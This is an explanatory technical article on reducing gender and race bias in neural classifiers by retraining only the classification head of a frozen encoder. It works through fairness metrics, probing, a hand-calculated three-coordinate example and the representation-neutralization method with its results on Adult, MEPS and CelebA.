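# Retraining only the classification head of a frozen encoder to reduce group bias

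## What it means to freeze an encoder and retrain its head

Retraining the classification head can reduce group bias in a neural network while leaving most of the network unchanged. Group bias means that the network's predictions or mistakes differ between groups, such as women and men. A network that sorts inputs into classes has two parts. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of census answers, into a list of numbers called the representation. The head turns that list into a prediction. Usually the head is a single linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Freezing the encoder means keeping its weights fixed, so retraining the head fits new weights to the same representations.

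In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) train a three-layer network on Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first layer is the encoder, which turns 98 input values into 50 numbers, and the other two layers form the head. They write the network as f(x) = c(g(x)), where g is the encoder and c is the head, and try to make its predictions less discriminatory by changing only c. The split between g and c is a choice, and in a variant they retrain only the last layer.

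People retrain only the head partly because it takes little compute. A linear head for a yes/no question on a 768-number representation has 768 weights and an intercept, and Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, could train 200 heads side by side on the same frozen chest X-ray representations. The encoder may also serve other tasks that a change would disturb, or it may be closed. For example, users can reach the chest X-ray model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* only through a programming interface that takes in images and returns features.

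### Why a head learns to use gender

In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) count 16,192 women in the Adult dataset, 11 percent of whom have the higher income, and 32,650 men, 30 percent of whom do. The table scales these counts down to 3,000 people and rounds the shares. The head and its predictions are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

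| Group | People | Predicted high income | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 100 | 40 | 40 (40%) |
| Women, low income | 900 | 18 | 882 (98%) |
| Men, high income | 600 | 420 | 420 (70%) |
| Men, low income | 1,400 | 140 | 1,260 (90%) |

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights that minimise the average loss over the training data. Suppose that a certain mix of schooling, occupation and working hours is four times as common among high earners as among low earners, for both women and men. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with this profile has a high income are four times the overall odds for their gender. Those overall odds are 600 to 1,400 (3 to 7) for men and 100 to 900 (1 to 9) for women. A man with this profile therefore has odds of 12 to 7, a probability of 63 percent, and a woman has odds of 4 to 9, or 31 percent.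 A head that minimises average loss comes as close to these two probabilities as the representation allows, and with a 50 percent cut-off it predicts a high income for the man and a low one for the woman.

A linear head does the same thing by addition. Its score is the logarithm of the odds, and gender shifts that score by ln(3/7) − ln(1/9), or about 1.35. If some weighted combination of the 50 numbers separates men from women, the head can lower the loss by using it to add 1.35 to the men's scores.

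The fit is correct, since 63 and 31 percent are the right frequencies for this population. But the two people differ only in gender, which by assumption should not affect the prediction. If all four groups were the same size, the odds would be 1 to 1 for both genders, the shift would be ln 1 = 0, and both people would get 80 percent. Deep Feature Reweighting relies on this when it refits the head on group-balanced data.

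### Three measures on one table

Demographic parity holds when the same share of each gender receives the favourable prediction, whatever the true labels. The head in the invented example predicts a high income for 58 of the 1,000 women (5.8 percent) and 560 of the 2,000 men (28 percent). Some researchers report the difference between these rates, which is 22.2 points here, while Du and colleagues report their ratio, which is 0.21 here and would be 1 at parity.

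Equalized odds requires women and men with the same true label to receive a high-income prediction at the same rate. Among high earners, the head correctly predicts a high income for 40 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men (the true positive rate). Among low earners, it wrongly predicts a high income for 2 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men (the false positive rate). Du and colleagues add the two signed differences (women minus men), which gives −0.30 − 0.08 = −0.38. Gaps of −0.10 and +0.10 in the two rates would add up to zero, so it is safer to look at each rate separately.

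Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies in the last column, here 40 percent for women with high incomes. This group's errors barely lower the average accuracy, which is 87 percent, because the group has only 100 of the 3,000 people.

These measures can disagree badly. A head that predicted a low income for everybody would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds and be right for 77 percent of the sample, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A head that made no errors would satisfy equalized odds and have a worst-group accuracy of 100 percent, yet fail demographic parity, because 10 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men have high incomes.

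Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state the general limit that under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 20 points here. If the head predicts a high income for 10 percent of each gender, it must be wrong about at least 400 of the 2,000 men. At 30 percent, it must be wrong about at least 200 of the 1,000 women. Any share in between splits the unavoidable errors between men and women.

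The same conflict appeared when they trained on a version of Adult with half the high earners removed from the demographic group that had fewer of them. They pushed the two groups' representations towards the same distribution, which is not head retraining because it changes the encoder's output. The parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40, and AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Matching the distributions separately within each income class reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a parity gap of 0.17.

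Even a classifier that ignores the attribute can treat groups unequally. Li and colleagues built synthetic data in which one group supplied about 1 percent of the training examples and needed a different decision boundary. The classifier they trained gave both groups positive predictions at the same rate, 33.3 percent, but its accuracy was 100 percent for the large group and 65 percent for the small one.

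### Encoded and used

A representation encodes gender if gender can be predicted from it better than by chance. Parikh and colleagues adopt this definition and point out that whether a representation meets it depends on the evaluation data as well as the model. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen representations to predict the attribute instead of the task label. A probe is in effect a new head. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applies this method to disease classifiers by freezing each feature extractor and training a new head to predict race, sex or age. Probes often succeed in predicting such attributes. For example, Askari and Golnari predicted patients' sex from the chest X-ray representations of three encoders with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00.

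A network uses gender if changing a person's gender, and nothing else about them, would change its prediction. A network can encode gender without using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose colour depends on the sum of two coordinates and shape on their difference. A head for colour weights the two coordinates equally, so shape has no effect on its output, but a probe on the same coordinates can still read shape perfectly. The paper concludes that a successful probe is a necessary but not sufficient condition for use.

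The shape probe in the example is linear, yet it finds a feature the colour head ignores. This conflicts with a common view, described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a linear probe reveals the features a network uses, while a more complex probe may pick up features the network ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives another reason for caution about probes, since a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

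Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both the encoding and the use of patient attributes on the same frozen representations. To test for use, they subtracted from the representation whatever a linear regression on the attribute could predict, refitted the diagnostic head, and recorded how far its AUROC dropped. Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes. The best predictor of use was how strongly the attribute was associated with the diagnosis in the data. The size of the log odds ratio, which was 1.35 in the income example, explained about half of the variation in these drops, and encoding strength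 added less than one percentage point to that.

Their test removes only the information that a linear model can use. A small neural network could still recover sex from the cleaned representations with an AUROC of 0.97. This makes little difference for a linear head, but a head with hidden layers, like the two-layer one that Du and colleagues use, might still use that information.

Retraining the head can change how much the classifier relies on gender, but the frozen encoder's representations stay the same, so a probe for gender gives the same result before and after. The bias can therefore return if someone later fits another head to the same representations by standard training, on data with the same skew, because that head will probably learn to use gender again.

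Encoding group information is not always a fault. A representation that held only occupation and working hours would still partly predict gender, because women and men differ on both. For this reason, Parikh and colleagues argue that removing everything that predicts group membership can also remove information the task needs. Retraining only the head avoids this loss because it leaves the encoder unchanged.

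### What a method has to know

Debiasing methods differ in the information they need. Some require knowing which coordinates (individual numbers in the representation) carry the sensitive attribute. *FairSplit* (2026), for example, works out a mask that divides the coordinates, then fits the head to the part it keeps. Du and colleagues mention older methods that rely on people to mark which input features are sensitive.

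A different requirement is group labels, which give each person's gender but not where the representation encodes it. Li and colleagues sorted the literature by this requirement. Among papers on predictions that depend on an attribute, 246 assume that the attribute is known and labelled, 8 that it is known but unlabelled, and 30 that it is unknown.

Retraining the head removes the need to know the coordinates, but some methods still need group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting uses them to balance the groups in its held-out set. Representation neutralization, the method of Du and colleagues, pairs people of different gender and the same income class. One version uses true gender labels, and another uses labels predicted by a second, deliberately biased model. Other methods fit the head without group labels. Evaluating any of these methods on demographic parity, equalized odds or worst-group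 accuracy between women and men still requires gender labels for at least some test data.

Nobody needs to know which coordinates encode gender, because the fit adjusts all the head's weights together. These methods change the examples, or the mixtures of examples, that the head trains on, so that gender no longer helps to predict income. The head then can't lower its loss by using gender, whether gender lies along a single coordinate or along a direction, which is a weighted combination of all 50. Reducing the bias is harder when the direction that carries gender also carries part of the signal for income, because a linear head cannot rely less on one without also relying somewhat less on the other.

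## A worked example: an attribute spread over every dimension

An example with three coordinates is small enough to work through by hand. It is original to this reference, so its numbers come from arithmetic and not from an experiment. Each person has a label y, which is +1 for a high income and −1 for a low one, and an attribute a, which is +1 for men and −1 for women. The encoder turns the person into the representation

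z = y·u + a·d + noise, with u = (2, 1, 0) and d = (1, 1, 1).

The representation shifts along the class direction u with income and along the group direction d with gender. The noise in each coordinate is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean representation is therefore (3, 2, 1) for high-income men, (1, 0, −1) for high-income women, (−1, 0, 1) for low-income men and (−3, −2, −1) for low-income women.

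In the skewed training data, the correlation between a and y is 0.8, so they agree for 90 percent of people (high-income men and low-income women) and disagree for the other 10 percent. This correlation is much stronger than in the census data, which makes its effect easier to see.

Since d has a 1 in every position, every coordinate carries information about gender. A method that deletes the coordinates carrying the attribute would have to delete all three, leaving nothing to predict income from.

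### Three heads on the same representation

A linear head has a weight vector w and predicts a high income when w·z is positive, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Least squares chooses the w that minimizes the average squared difference between w·z and y. The best w always has the form αu + βd, because any direction at right angles to both u and d contains only noise.

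This leaves two equations for α and β. Their coefficients come from u·u = 5, d·d = 3 and u·d = 3. On group-balanced data, where gender says nothing about income, the equations are

6α + 3β = 1 and 3α + 4β = 0,

so α = 4/15 and β = −3/15. The weights are (5, 1, −3) divided by 15, and the division does not matter because only the sign of the score counts. On the skewed data the equations become

8.4α + 5.4β = 1 and 7α + 6.4β = 0.8,

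which give α ≈ 0.130 and β ≈ −0.018, or weights proportional to (1.87, 0.87, −0.13).

For comparison, a third head must ignore d, so w·d = 0. Least squares with this constraint gives w = u − d = (1, 0, −1) on either dataset.

A head's accuracy can be calculated from its score, y(w·u) + a(w·d) + noise, where the noise is normal with a standard deviation equal to the length of w. For the balanced head, w·u = 11, w·d = 3 and the length of w is √35, or about 5.92. Where a and y agree, the first two terms add up to 14, which is 2.37 standard deviations from the cut-off, so the accuracy is 99.1 percent. Where they disagree, the terms partly cancel, leaving 8, or 1.35 standard deviations, and the accuracy is 91.2 percent.

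| Head | Weights | a and y agree | a and y disagree | All people in the skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed head | (1.87, 0.87, −0.13) | 99.98% | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| Balanced head | (5, 1, −3) | 99.1% | 91.2% | 98.3% |
| Attribute-free head | (1, 0, −1) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, derive general formulas for least-squares heads when each group is normally distributed with the same spread. Their formulas give the same skewed and balanced heads, apart from scale. They also prove that, with unlimited data, balancing the groups by discarding examples gives the same result as giving the rare groups more weight.

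Replacing the skewed head with the balanced head lowers accuracy by about one point where a and y agree and raises it by almost eight where they disagree. Average accuracy on the skewed data stays at 98.3 percent. The attribute-free head gains less than one further point in the disagreeing groups and loses seven in the groups that make up most of the data. That is a poor tradeoff unless equal accuracy across the groups is itself the aim.

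No linear head can exceed 92.1 percent accuracy in both disagreeing groups, because the representations in those groups are y·(1, 0, −1) plus noise and the attribute-free head already has weights (1, 0, −1).

The skewed head uses gender because doing so lowers the average loss, as in the census example. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, work out how least squares divides its weight when a task signal and a shortcut both correlate with the label. The signal's share is the shortcut's noise variance divided by the sum of the two noise variances. If the signal's noise variance is three times the shortcut's, the signal gets a quarter of the weight. The same trade-off affects encoder training. Ye and colleagues show that when the signal is the noisier of the two, standard training can produce an encoder from which even a new head recovers the label poorly. The three-coordinate example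 leaves out this problem because it takes the length of u as given.

### Spread is not the obstacle

The attribute-free head subtracts the third coordinate from the first. Gender adds the same amount to both, so it cancels, leaving 2y plus noise. This works even if every coordinate contains gender, as long as gender cancels in some combination of them.

Deleting the third coordinate lowers accuracy, even though it holds no income signal (u has a 0 there). A coordinate that measures only gender is useful because the head can subtract it from coordinates that measure both gender and income. With only the first two coordinates, the best head that ignores gender computes the first minus the second, and its accuracy falls from 92.1 to 76.0 percent. The balanced head's accuracy in the disagreeing groups falls from 91.2 to 84.1 percent.

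Spreading the attribute over more dimensions can even help. Suppose the representation has 50 coordinates, with u still in the first two and d equal to 1 in all 50. The attribute-free head then reaches 98.6 percent in every group, because 48 coordinates now help to measure gender and only two mix it with income. In real encoders the task signal is usually spread out too, and the result then depends on how much the two directions overlap.

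*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) reports the difference between deleting and reweighting in a real network. The experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. An ordinary linear head on the 2,048 frozen coordinates of ResNet-50, an image network, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2 percent.

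They then ranked the coordinates by how much each depended on the bird's pixels rather than the background, and kept the best 100. Worst-group accuracy rose only to 67.7 percent. With DINOv2, another image network, deleting coordinates this way made the results worse. Next they trained a linear map on group-balanced data to recombine the ResNet-50 coordinates into one part for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else. A head on the bird part reached 78.7 percent, and 81.7 percent when they kept only that part's 20 strongest directions.

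A linear head on all the original coordinates did about as well, at 82.9 percent, when it was fitted to equal numbers of images with land and water backgrounds. The unmodified representation already contained the information needed to discount the background, but the skewed training data had kept the ordinary head from using it well.

The hand calculation assumes unlimited data and no penalty on large weights. Both assumptions matter in practice. A penalty favors directions along which the representation varies a lot, because these need only small weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) simulates a label and an attribute that agree for 90 percent of 1,000 training examples, as in the skewed data here, but with a shortcut five times as large as the task signal. An ordinary logistic head relied on the shortcut.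 Whitening, which rescales the representation so that every direction varies equally, reduced that reliance.

### Overlap between the two directions

The head trained on balanced data still uses gender. It has w·d = 3 and w·u = 11, so a change of gender shifts its score 27 percent as much as a change of income does, compared with 56 percent for the skewed head.

The reason is that u and d overlap. All three heads have the form u − c·d, where c is 0.13 for the skewed head, 0.75 for the balanced head and 1 for the attribute-free head. Using u alone would average out the noise best, but u·d = 3, so the score would depend heavily on gender. Subtracting some of d removes gender, but it also reduces the income signal faster than the noise. Least squares sets c at the point where subtracting slightly more of d would add more error than it removes.

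For noise of variance 1, the balanced fit always gives c = (u·d)/(1 + d·d), and the remaining reliance on gender, w·d, has the same value, which is 3/4 here. If u and d were at right angles, u·d would be 0 and the balanced head would ignore gender completely. Welfert and colleagues assume an equivalent condition when they prove that balancing the groups lowers the worst-group error. Real representations need not meet this condition, and this example does not, but balancing still helps here. A stronger attribute can also leave less reliance on gender. Doubling d to (2, 2, 2) reduces w·d from 0.75 to 6/13, or about 0.46, because the head can measure gender more precisely and subtract it more fully.

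How much accuracy the head loses by ignoring d completely depends on the angle between u and d. The head can then use only the part of u at right angles to d, whose length is the length of u times the sine of the angle. In the example, the angle is 39 degrees and u has length √5, so the usable part has length √2, which gives the accuracy of 92.1 percent. The next table keeps the lengths of u and d fixed and changes only the angle.

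| Angle between u and d | Attribute-free head, every group | Balanced head, a and y disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 60° | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| 39° (the example) | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| 20° | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| 0° | 50.0% | 69.3% |

At zero degrees, income and gender move the representation along the same line. A head that ignores this line has only noise to use, so it performs at chance. The balanced head does better only because income moves the representation further than gender does (√5 against √3). Its gap is large because it classifies nearly everyone correctly where a and y agree.

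In practice, making a head ignore d means estimating d, usually from group labels, and removing it from the representation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if one then refits a linear head without a weight penalty, all projections that remove the same direction give the same predictions, even those that distort the rest of the representation less. A more careful erasure method therefore cannot avoid the losses in the table, and it can also remove the wrong direction. In the skewed data, the average difference between men and women is 2(d + 0.8u), which includes income signal. Removing that direction would take out much more of the income signal than removing d as estimated on balanced data.

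### A signal that only a combination reveals

So far income has had its own direction. Suppose instead that u encodes an occupational pattern b, also +1 or −1, that goes with high income for men and low income for women. Then z = b·u + a·d + noise, and y is +1 when a and b match and −1 when they differ. In this relationship, called exclusive-or, a and b together determine y, but neither predicts it alone.

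The two high-income groups now have averages at u + d and −(u + d), and the two low-income groups at u − d and −(u − d). For any linear head, the scores at two opposite points add up to twice the intercept, the constant that the head adds to every score. Giving both high-income points positive scores therefore requires a positive intercept, while giving both low-income points negative scores requires a negative one. No head can do both, so at least one of the four groups has an accuracy of 50 percent or less, whatever the weights and however balanced the data. With four groups of equal size, least squares sets every weight to zero.

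Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran this test with two ±1 values mixed at random into 64 coordinates. A linear probe for whether the values matched was 50.1 percent accurate, which is chance. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply coordinates together, was 100 percent accurate. All the information was present, and its spread over 64 coordinates did not matter. This is why *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe does not show that information is absent.

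Fitting a separate linear head for each gender is one way around the problem. Since y equals b for men and −b for women, each head has an ordinary linear task and reaches 98.7 percent accuracy. Separate heads would also help in the original example, where each could have its own cut-off, raising accuracy from the attribute-free head's 92.1 percent to 98.7 percent in every group. But the classifier would need each person's gender as an input when making predictions, and many applications rule that out.

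*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for splitting the head. In its model, the task signal and the shortcut are at right angles to each other, with strengths 1 and 2. The best single head ignores the shortcut and is wrong for 15.9 percent of people in each subgroup. Two heads, one for examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and one for examples where it does not, are each wrong for 1.3 percent.

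This comparison overstates the benefit of using two heads, because choosing between them requires knowing whether the shortcut agrees with the label, which is nearly the same as knowing the label. Garg and colleagues recognise that the real gain depends on how well their method guesses the subgroup. The method builds a tree of heads, sorting training examples by whether an earlier head classified them correctly.

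### What a deeper head adds and risks

A head with a hidden layer can solve exclusive-or without separate heads for each gender. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and a label of +1 when they differ, the function ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) always gives the correct label. A small network can compute it with four hidden units, two for each absolute value. The encoder can also combine the inputs in one of its layers. The combination may then have its own direction in the representation, which a linear head can use. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds that in a small network this takes much larger weights, up to 13.3 compared with 4 for a plain input. The usual penalty on large weights therefore favours the plain input, which might be a shortcut.

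A full quadratic head is more flexible than a linear one, so it is more likely to overfit. On 768 coordinates it has 296,065 parameters, against 769 for a linear head. Lee and Kondor tested heads on a real exclusive-or task, predicting from a language model's representations whether a subject and verb agree in number. For the largest of three models, the AUROC was 0.755 for the linear head, 0.872 for the full quadratic head and 0.955 for a restricted head that multiplied two weighted sums. The full quadratic head scored at least 0.995 on its training data with every model, which means much of what it learned did not carry over to new examples. Overfitting is a serious concern for retraining because the held-out sets are often small.

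A more flexible head can recover attribute information that a linear one cannot, as with the cleaned chest X-ray representations. *FairSplit* tests this on face photographs. In one comparison, standard training had an equalized odds gap of 75.0 points, which the method reduced to 5.2 with a linear head but only to 11.0 with a non-linear one.

Finally, a deeper head may not learn the combination if an easier shortcut is available. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a network with one hidden layer trained to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, while a third input agreed with the label most of the time. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and very quickly. Once the network uses that input to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to further training,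 and the exclusive-or signal stops growing. If the examples where the shortcut fails are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with enough data to learn exclusive-or when there is no shortcut.

In their simulations, the network could learn the exclusive-or signal when exceptions to the shortcut were more common, but some of its units still relied on the shortcut. When the groups are perfectly balanced, the third input carries no information about the label and no longer competes with the exclusive-or signal, so a deep head needs well-balanced data even more than a linear one. The head that Du and colleagues retrain faces the same risks, and they try to limit its use of gender by training it on averaged representations of people from different groups.

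## Averaging pairs of people from different groups: representation neutralization

Du and colleagues' method, representation neutralization for fairness (RNF), averages the representations of two people who have the same label but belong to different groups, such as a man and a woman who both earn more than $50,000. The head is trained on these midpoints, which are meant to look neither male nor female so that it can't learn to rely on gender. Averaging acts on all 50 coordinates at once, so the method doesn't require knowing which dimensions encode gender.

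### From the biased teacher to the new head

Du and colleagues first train a network with standard training. They call this biased network the teacher. They then freeze its encoder and retrain only the head. For each person in a training batch, the algorithm randomly picks a second person from the same batch with the same label but a different group. The head c receives the midpoint of their representations z₁ and z₂, ½z₁ + ½z₂.

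The target for this midpoint comes from the teacher's predictions for the two people and not from the true label. The algorithm divides the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature, which pulls the resulting probabilities towards 50 percent, and averages the two. Suppose the teacher gives the man a 95 percent chance of a high income and the woman 60 percent. At a temperature of 2, the value used for Adult, these become 81 and 55 percent, and the target is 68 percent. The midpoint loss is the squared distance from that target:

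L_mid = [c(½z₁ + ½z₂) − (½p₁ + ½p₂)]²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the softened probabilities. A smoothing loss then compares the head's output at the midpoint with its output at mixtures closer to the first person:

L_smooth = Σ |c(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) − c(½z₁ + ½z₂)|, summed over λ = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

At λ = 0.9, the mixture is 90% the man's representation and 10% the woman's, or the reverse. If the head relies on gender, its output changes as the mixture moves away from the midpoint, and the smoothing loss grows. The total loss is L_mid + α·L_smooth, and raising α shrinks group gaps but lowers accuracy.

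The averaging happens only in training. When the network makes a prediction, the head receives one person's representation, which still contains gender information. For three groups, Du and colleagues propose averaging three representations in the same way.

### Proxy labels for people whose group is unknown

Pairing a man with a woman requires knowing each person's gender. When the training data lack this information, Du and colleagues guess it from the behaviour of another network, which they deliberately make more biased than the teacher by training it with generalized cross entropy. This loss equals (1 − f^q)/q, where f is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, it becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log f.

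The gradient of the new loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by f^q, so examples the network already gets right count for more. With q = 0.6, the value used for MEPS, the multiplier is 0.94 for an example with f = 0.9 and 0.25 for one with f = 0.1. Examples that fit the shortcut are easy to get right early in training, so the network relies on the shortcut even more.

The algorithm then splits the people within each label by the biased network's confidence. Among high earners, it marks the confident cases as men and the others as women, and among low earners it does the reverse. On Adult, the differences in confidence behind this rule are small. Among high earners, the biased network's average probability of a high income is 0.078 higher for men than for women. Among low earners, its average probability of a low income is 0.113 higher for women than for men.

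Du and colleagues set the share of people on each side of the split to whatever gives the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on validation data. The method therefore still needs true group labels for the validation set, which has 3,000 people for the Adult dataset.

Predictions that are independent of the guessed group can still depend on the true group, even when the guess is the most probable group for each input. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives examples.

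### What each loss does in the three-coordinate example

We can use the worked example with u = (2, 1, 0) and d = (1, 1, 1) to check which part of RNF reduces the bias. A man and a woman with the same label y have the representations y·u + d + noise and y·u − d + noise. Averaging the two representations cancels the group offset d and leaves y·u plus noise with half the usual variance. The offset would still cancel if we rotated or mixed the coordinates.

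But training on midpoints without d also doesn't penalize the head for responding to d. If the targets are the true labels, least squares picks weights proportional to u = (2, 1, 0), since u is the best direction for separating the labels once gender is removed from the data. Real people's representations still contain d, and this head responds to it strongly, with w·d = 3 compared with w·u = 5. Its accuracy is 99.98 percent where income and gender agree and 81.4 percent where they disagree, the latter slightly worse than the skewed head's 83.4 percent.

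In this example, the midpoint loss does not change the skewed head's decisions when that head is the teacher and its predictions are the targets. A linear head's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so the teacher already fits averaged scores perfectly. Softened probabilities are not linear in the score, but the expected target at a midpoint still rises with the teacher's score there and passes 50 percent where that score is zero, so the best possible fit reproduces the teacher's decisions.

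For a linear head, the remaining term, the smoothing loss, does penalize weight on d. Moving from the midpoint to a mixture λ changes the score by (λ − ½)·w·(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ − z₂ is 2d plus noise (or −2d plus noise if the woman comes first). Replacing the absolute value with a square simplifies the algebra. Training then minimizes (w·midpoint − y)² + k·(w·(z₁ − z₂))², and the solution is w = u − c·d with c = 24k/(1 + 28k).

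| Training on pairs | Weights | a and y agree | a and y disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, true labels, no smoothing | (2, 1, 0) | 99.98% | 81.4% |
| Midpoints, teacher's predictions, no smoothing | (1.87, 0.87, −0.13) | 99.98% | 83.4% |
| Midpoints, true labels, smoothing with k = ¼ | (5, 1, −3) | 99.1% | 91.2% |
| Midpoints, true labels, very strong smoothing | (8, 1, −6) | 97.7% | 91.8% |

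When k = ¼, the result is exactly the balanced head, because the squared error at the midpoint plus a quarter of the squared difference in scores equals the average of the two people's squared errors. Training on midpoints with that much smoothing is therefore the same as least squares on equal numbers of men and women.

Stronger smoothing reduces the effect of gender further, so that a change of gender shifts the score 18 percent as much as a change of income, compared with 27 percent for the balanced head. This ratio never reaches zero because z₁ − z₂ also contains noise, and the penalty discourages weight on that too. Once smoothing is strong, using the teacher's scores as targets makes little difference, and gives 97.6 and 91.8 percent.

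Du and colleagues use the absolute value, and with it too strong a penalty pushes every weight to zero. With a penalty just below that strength, the accuracies are 97.5 and 91.8 percent, almost the same as with the square. A mild penalty already helps. With true labels as targets and α = 0.07, accuracy is 88.0 percent where income and gender disagree.

Proxy labels weaken the effect. Suppose the biased network is the skewed head, and the algorithm labels the lowest-scoring tenth of high earners as women, which matches their true share. About 74 percent of those people are women and the rest are men. A low score also reflects noise along the income direction. As a result, the two proxy groups differ on average by about 1.3d + 0.5u, and smoothing between them penalizes some of the income signal along with gender.

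Averaging fails completely in the exclusive-or case because the average representations of high-earning men and high-earning women, u + d and −(u + d), have a midpoint of zero. The low earners' midpoint is also zero, so the midpoints contain no information about income.

Unlike this sketch, the real heads on Adult and MEPS have two layers with a nonlinearity between them, which could help or hurt. Such a head can behave differently at the midpoints, where few real people may lie, than at the representations it receives in use. The smoothing loss limits this difference, but only for mixtures up to nine parts to one.

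### The theorem and its assumptions

Du and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the average loss can differ between the two groups:

gap ≤ ε_p·(λ_z·ε_c + ε_L)

The factor ε_p is the largest difference between the teacher's probabilities for a person from one group and a person from the other. The constant λ_z limits the distance between two representations, relative to the difference in their teacher probabilities. The term ε_c measures how steeply the loss changes around the midpoints, and retraining should make it small. The term ε_L caps the loss.

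The bound is tight only when ε_p is small, that is, when the teacher already gives nearly the same probability to members of different groups. The theorem pairs people by group alone, so the condition also covers a high-earning man and a low-earning woman. Any teacher that predicts income well gives the man a probability near 1 and the woman a probability near 0. Then ε_p is close to 1 and the bound is at least about ε_L. The gap can never exceed ε_L anyway, so the theorem adds nothing.

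The assumption about λ_z is even harder to meet. It requires the distance between two representations to be at most λ_z times the difference in their teacher probabilities, so two people with the same probability must have identical representations. In the three-coordinate example, all the representations on a plane have the same score, and the encoder for Adult outputs 50 coordinates.

The theorem also measures loss against the teacher's probabilities, not the true labels. A head that copied a biased teacher equally closely for men and women could therefore have a small gap in loss. The bound guarantees neither demographic parity nor equalized odds, so the case for RNF depends on its experiments.

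### Results on income, medical care and hair

Du and colleagues tested RNF on three datasets. Adult has 33,120 training examples. MEPS, a survey of medical spending, has 11,362, and the task is to predict whether a person uses a lot of medical care, with race (white or non-white) as the sensitive attribute. CelebA has 194,599 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict wavy hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Standard training on this task puts men at a disadvantage. For CelebA, the frozen encoder is the convolutional part of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and the head has two layers.

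"Fairness via Representation Neutralization" compares RNF with two methods that need true group labels. Adversarial training changes the encoder so that a second classifier cannot predict the group from the representation. Equalized-odds regularization adds the equalized odds gap to the loss. Each method has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so the paper compares their accuracy-fairness curves, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

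With proxy labels, RNF did about as well as adversarial training, and in some cases better. Using true group labels instead of proxies improved its fairness results by 10 percent on average across datasets and measures. Equalized-odds regularization matched the true-label version on equalized odds but did little for demographic parity. Adversarial training lost more accuracy than the other methods and was unstable, especially on images.

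Changing the representation can do much more harm than that. When Parikh and colleagues applied their distribution matching to Dutch census data, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to about 0.3.

For MEPS, Du and colleagues also report single points for several variants. The parity ratio should be close to 1 and the equalized odds sum close to 0.

| Model on MEPS | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds sum |
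|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.862 | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| Deliberately biased network | 0.860 | 0.839 | −0.249 |
| RNF, random group labels | 0.856 | 0.902 | −0.163 |
| RNF, proxy labels from a standard network | 0.842 | 0.936 | −0.128 |
| RNF, proxy labels from the biased network | 0.839 | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| The same, last layer only | 0.837 | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| RNF on an adversarially trained encoder | 0.826 | 0.971 | −0.085 |
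| RNF on an encoder trained with equalized-odds regularization | 0.834 | 0.980 | −0.049 |

Accuracy falls almost step by step as fairness improves, so it is hard to tell from single points whether the biased network gives better proxy labels than a standard one or whether its labels push the head further along the same trade-off. The difference in parity ratio between the two, 0.028, is larger than expected from chance alone, as the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.006 in a separate check over five seeds.

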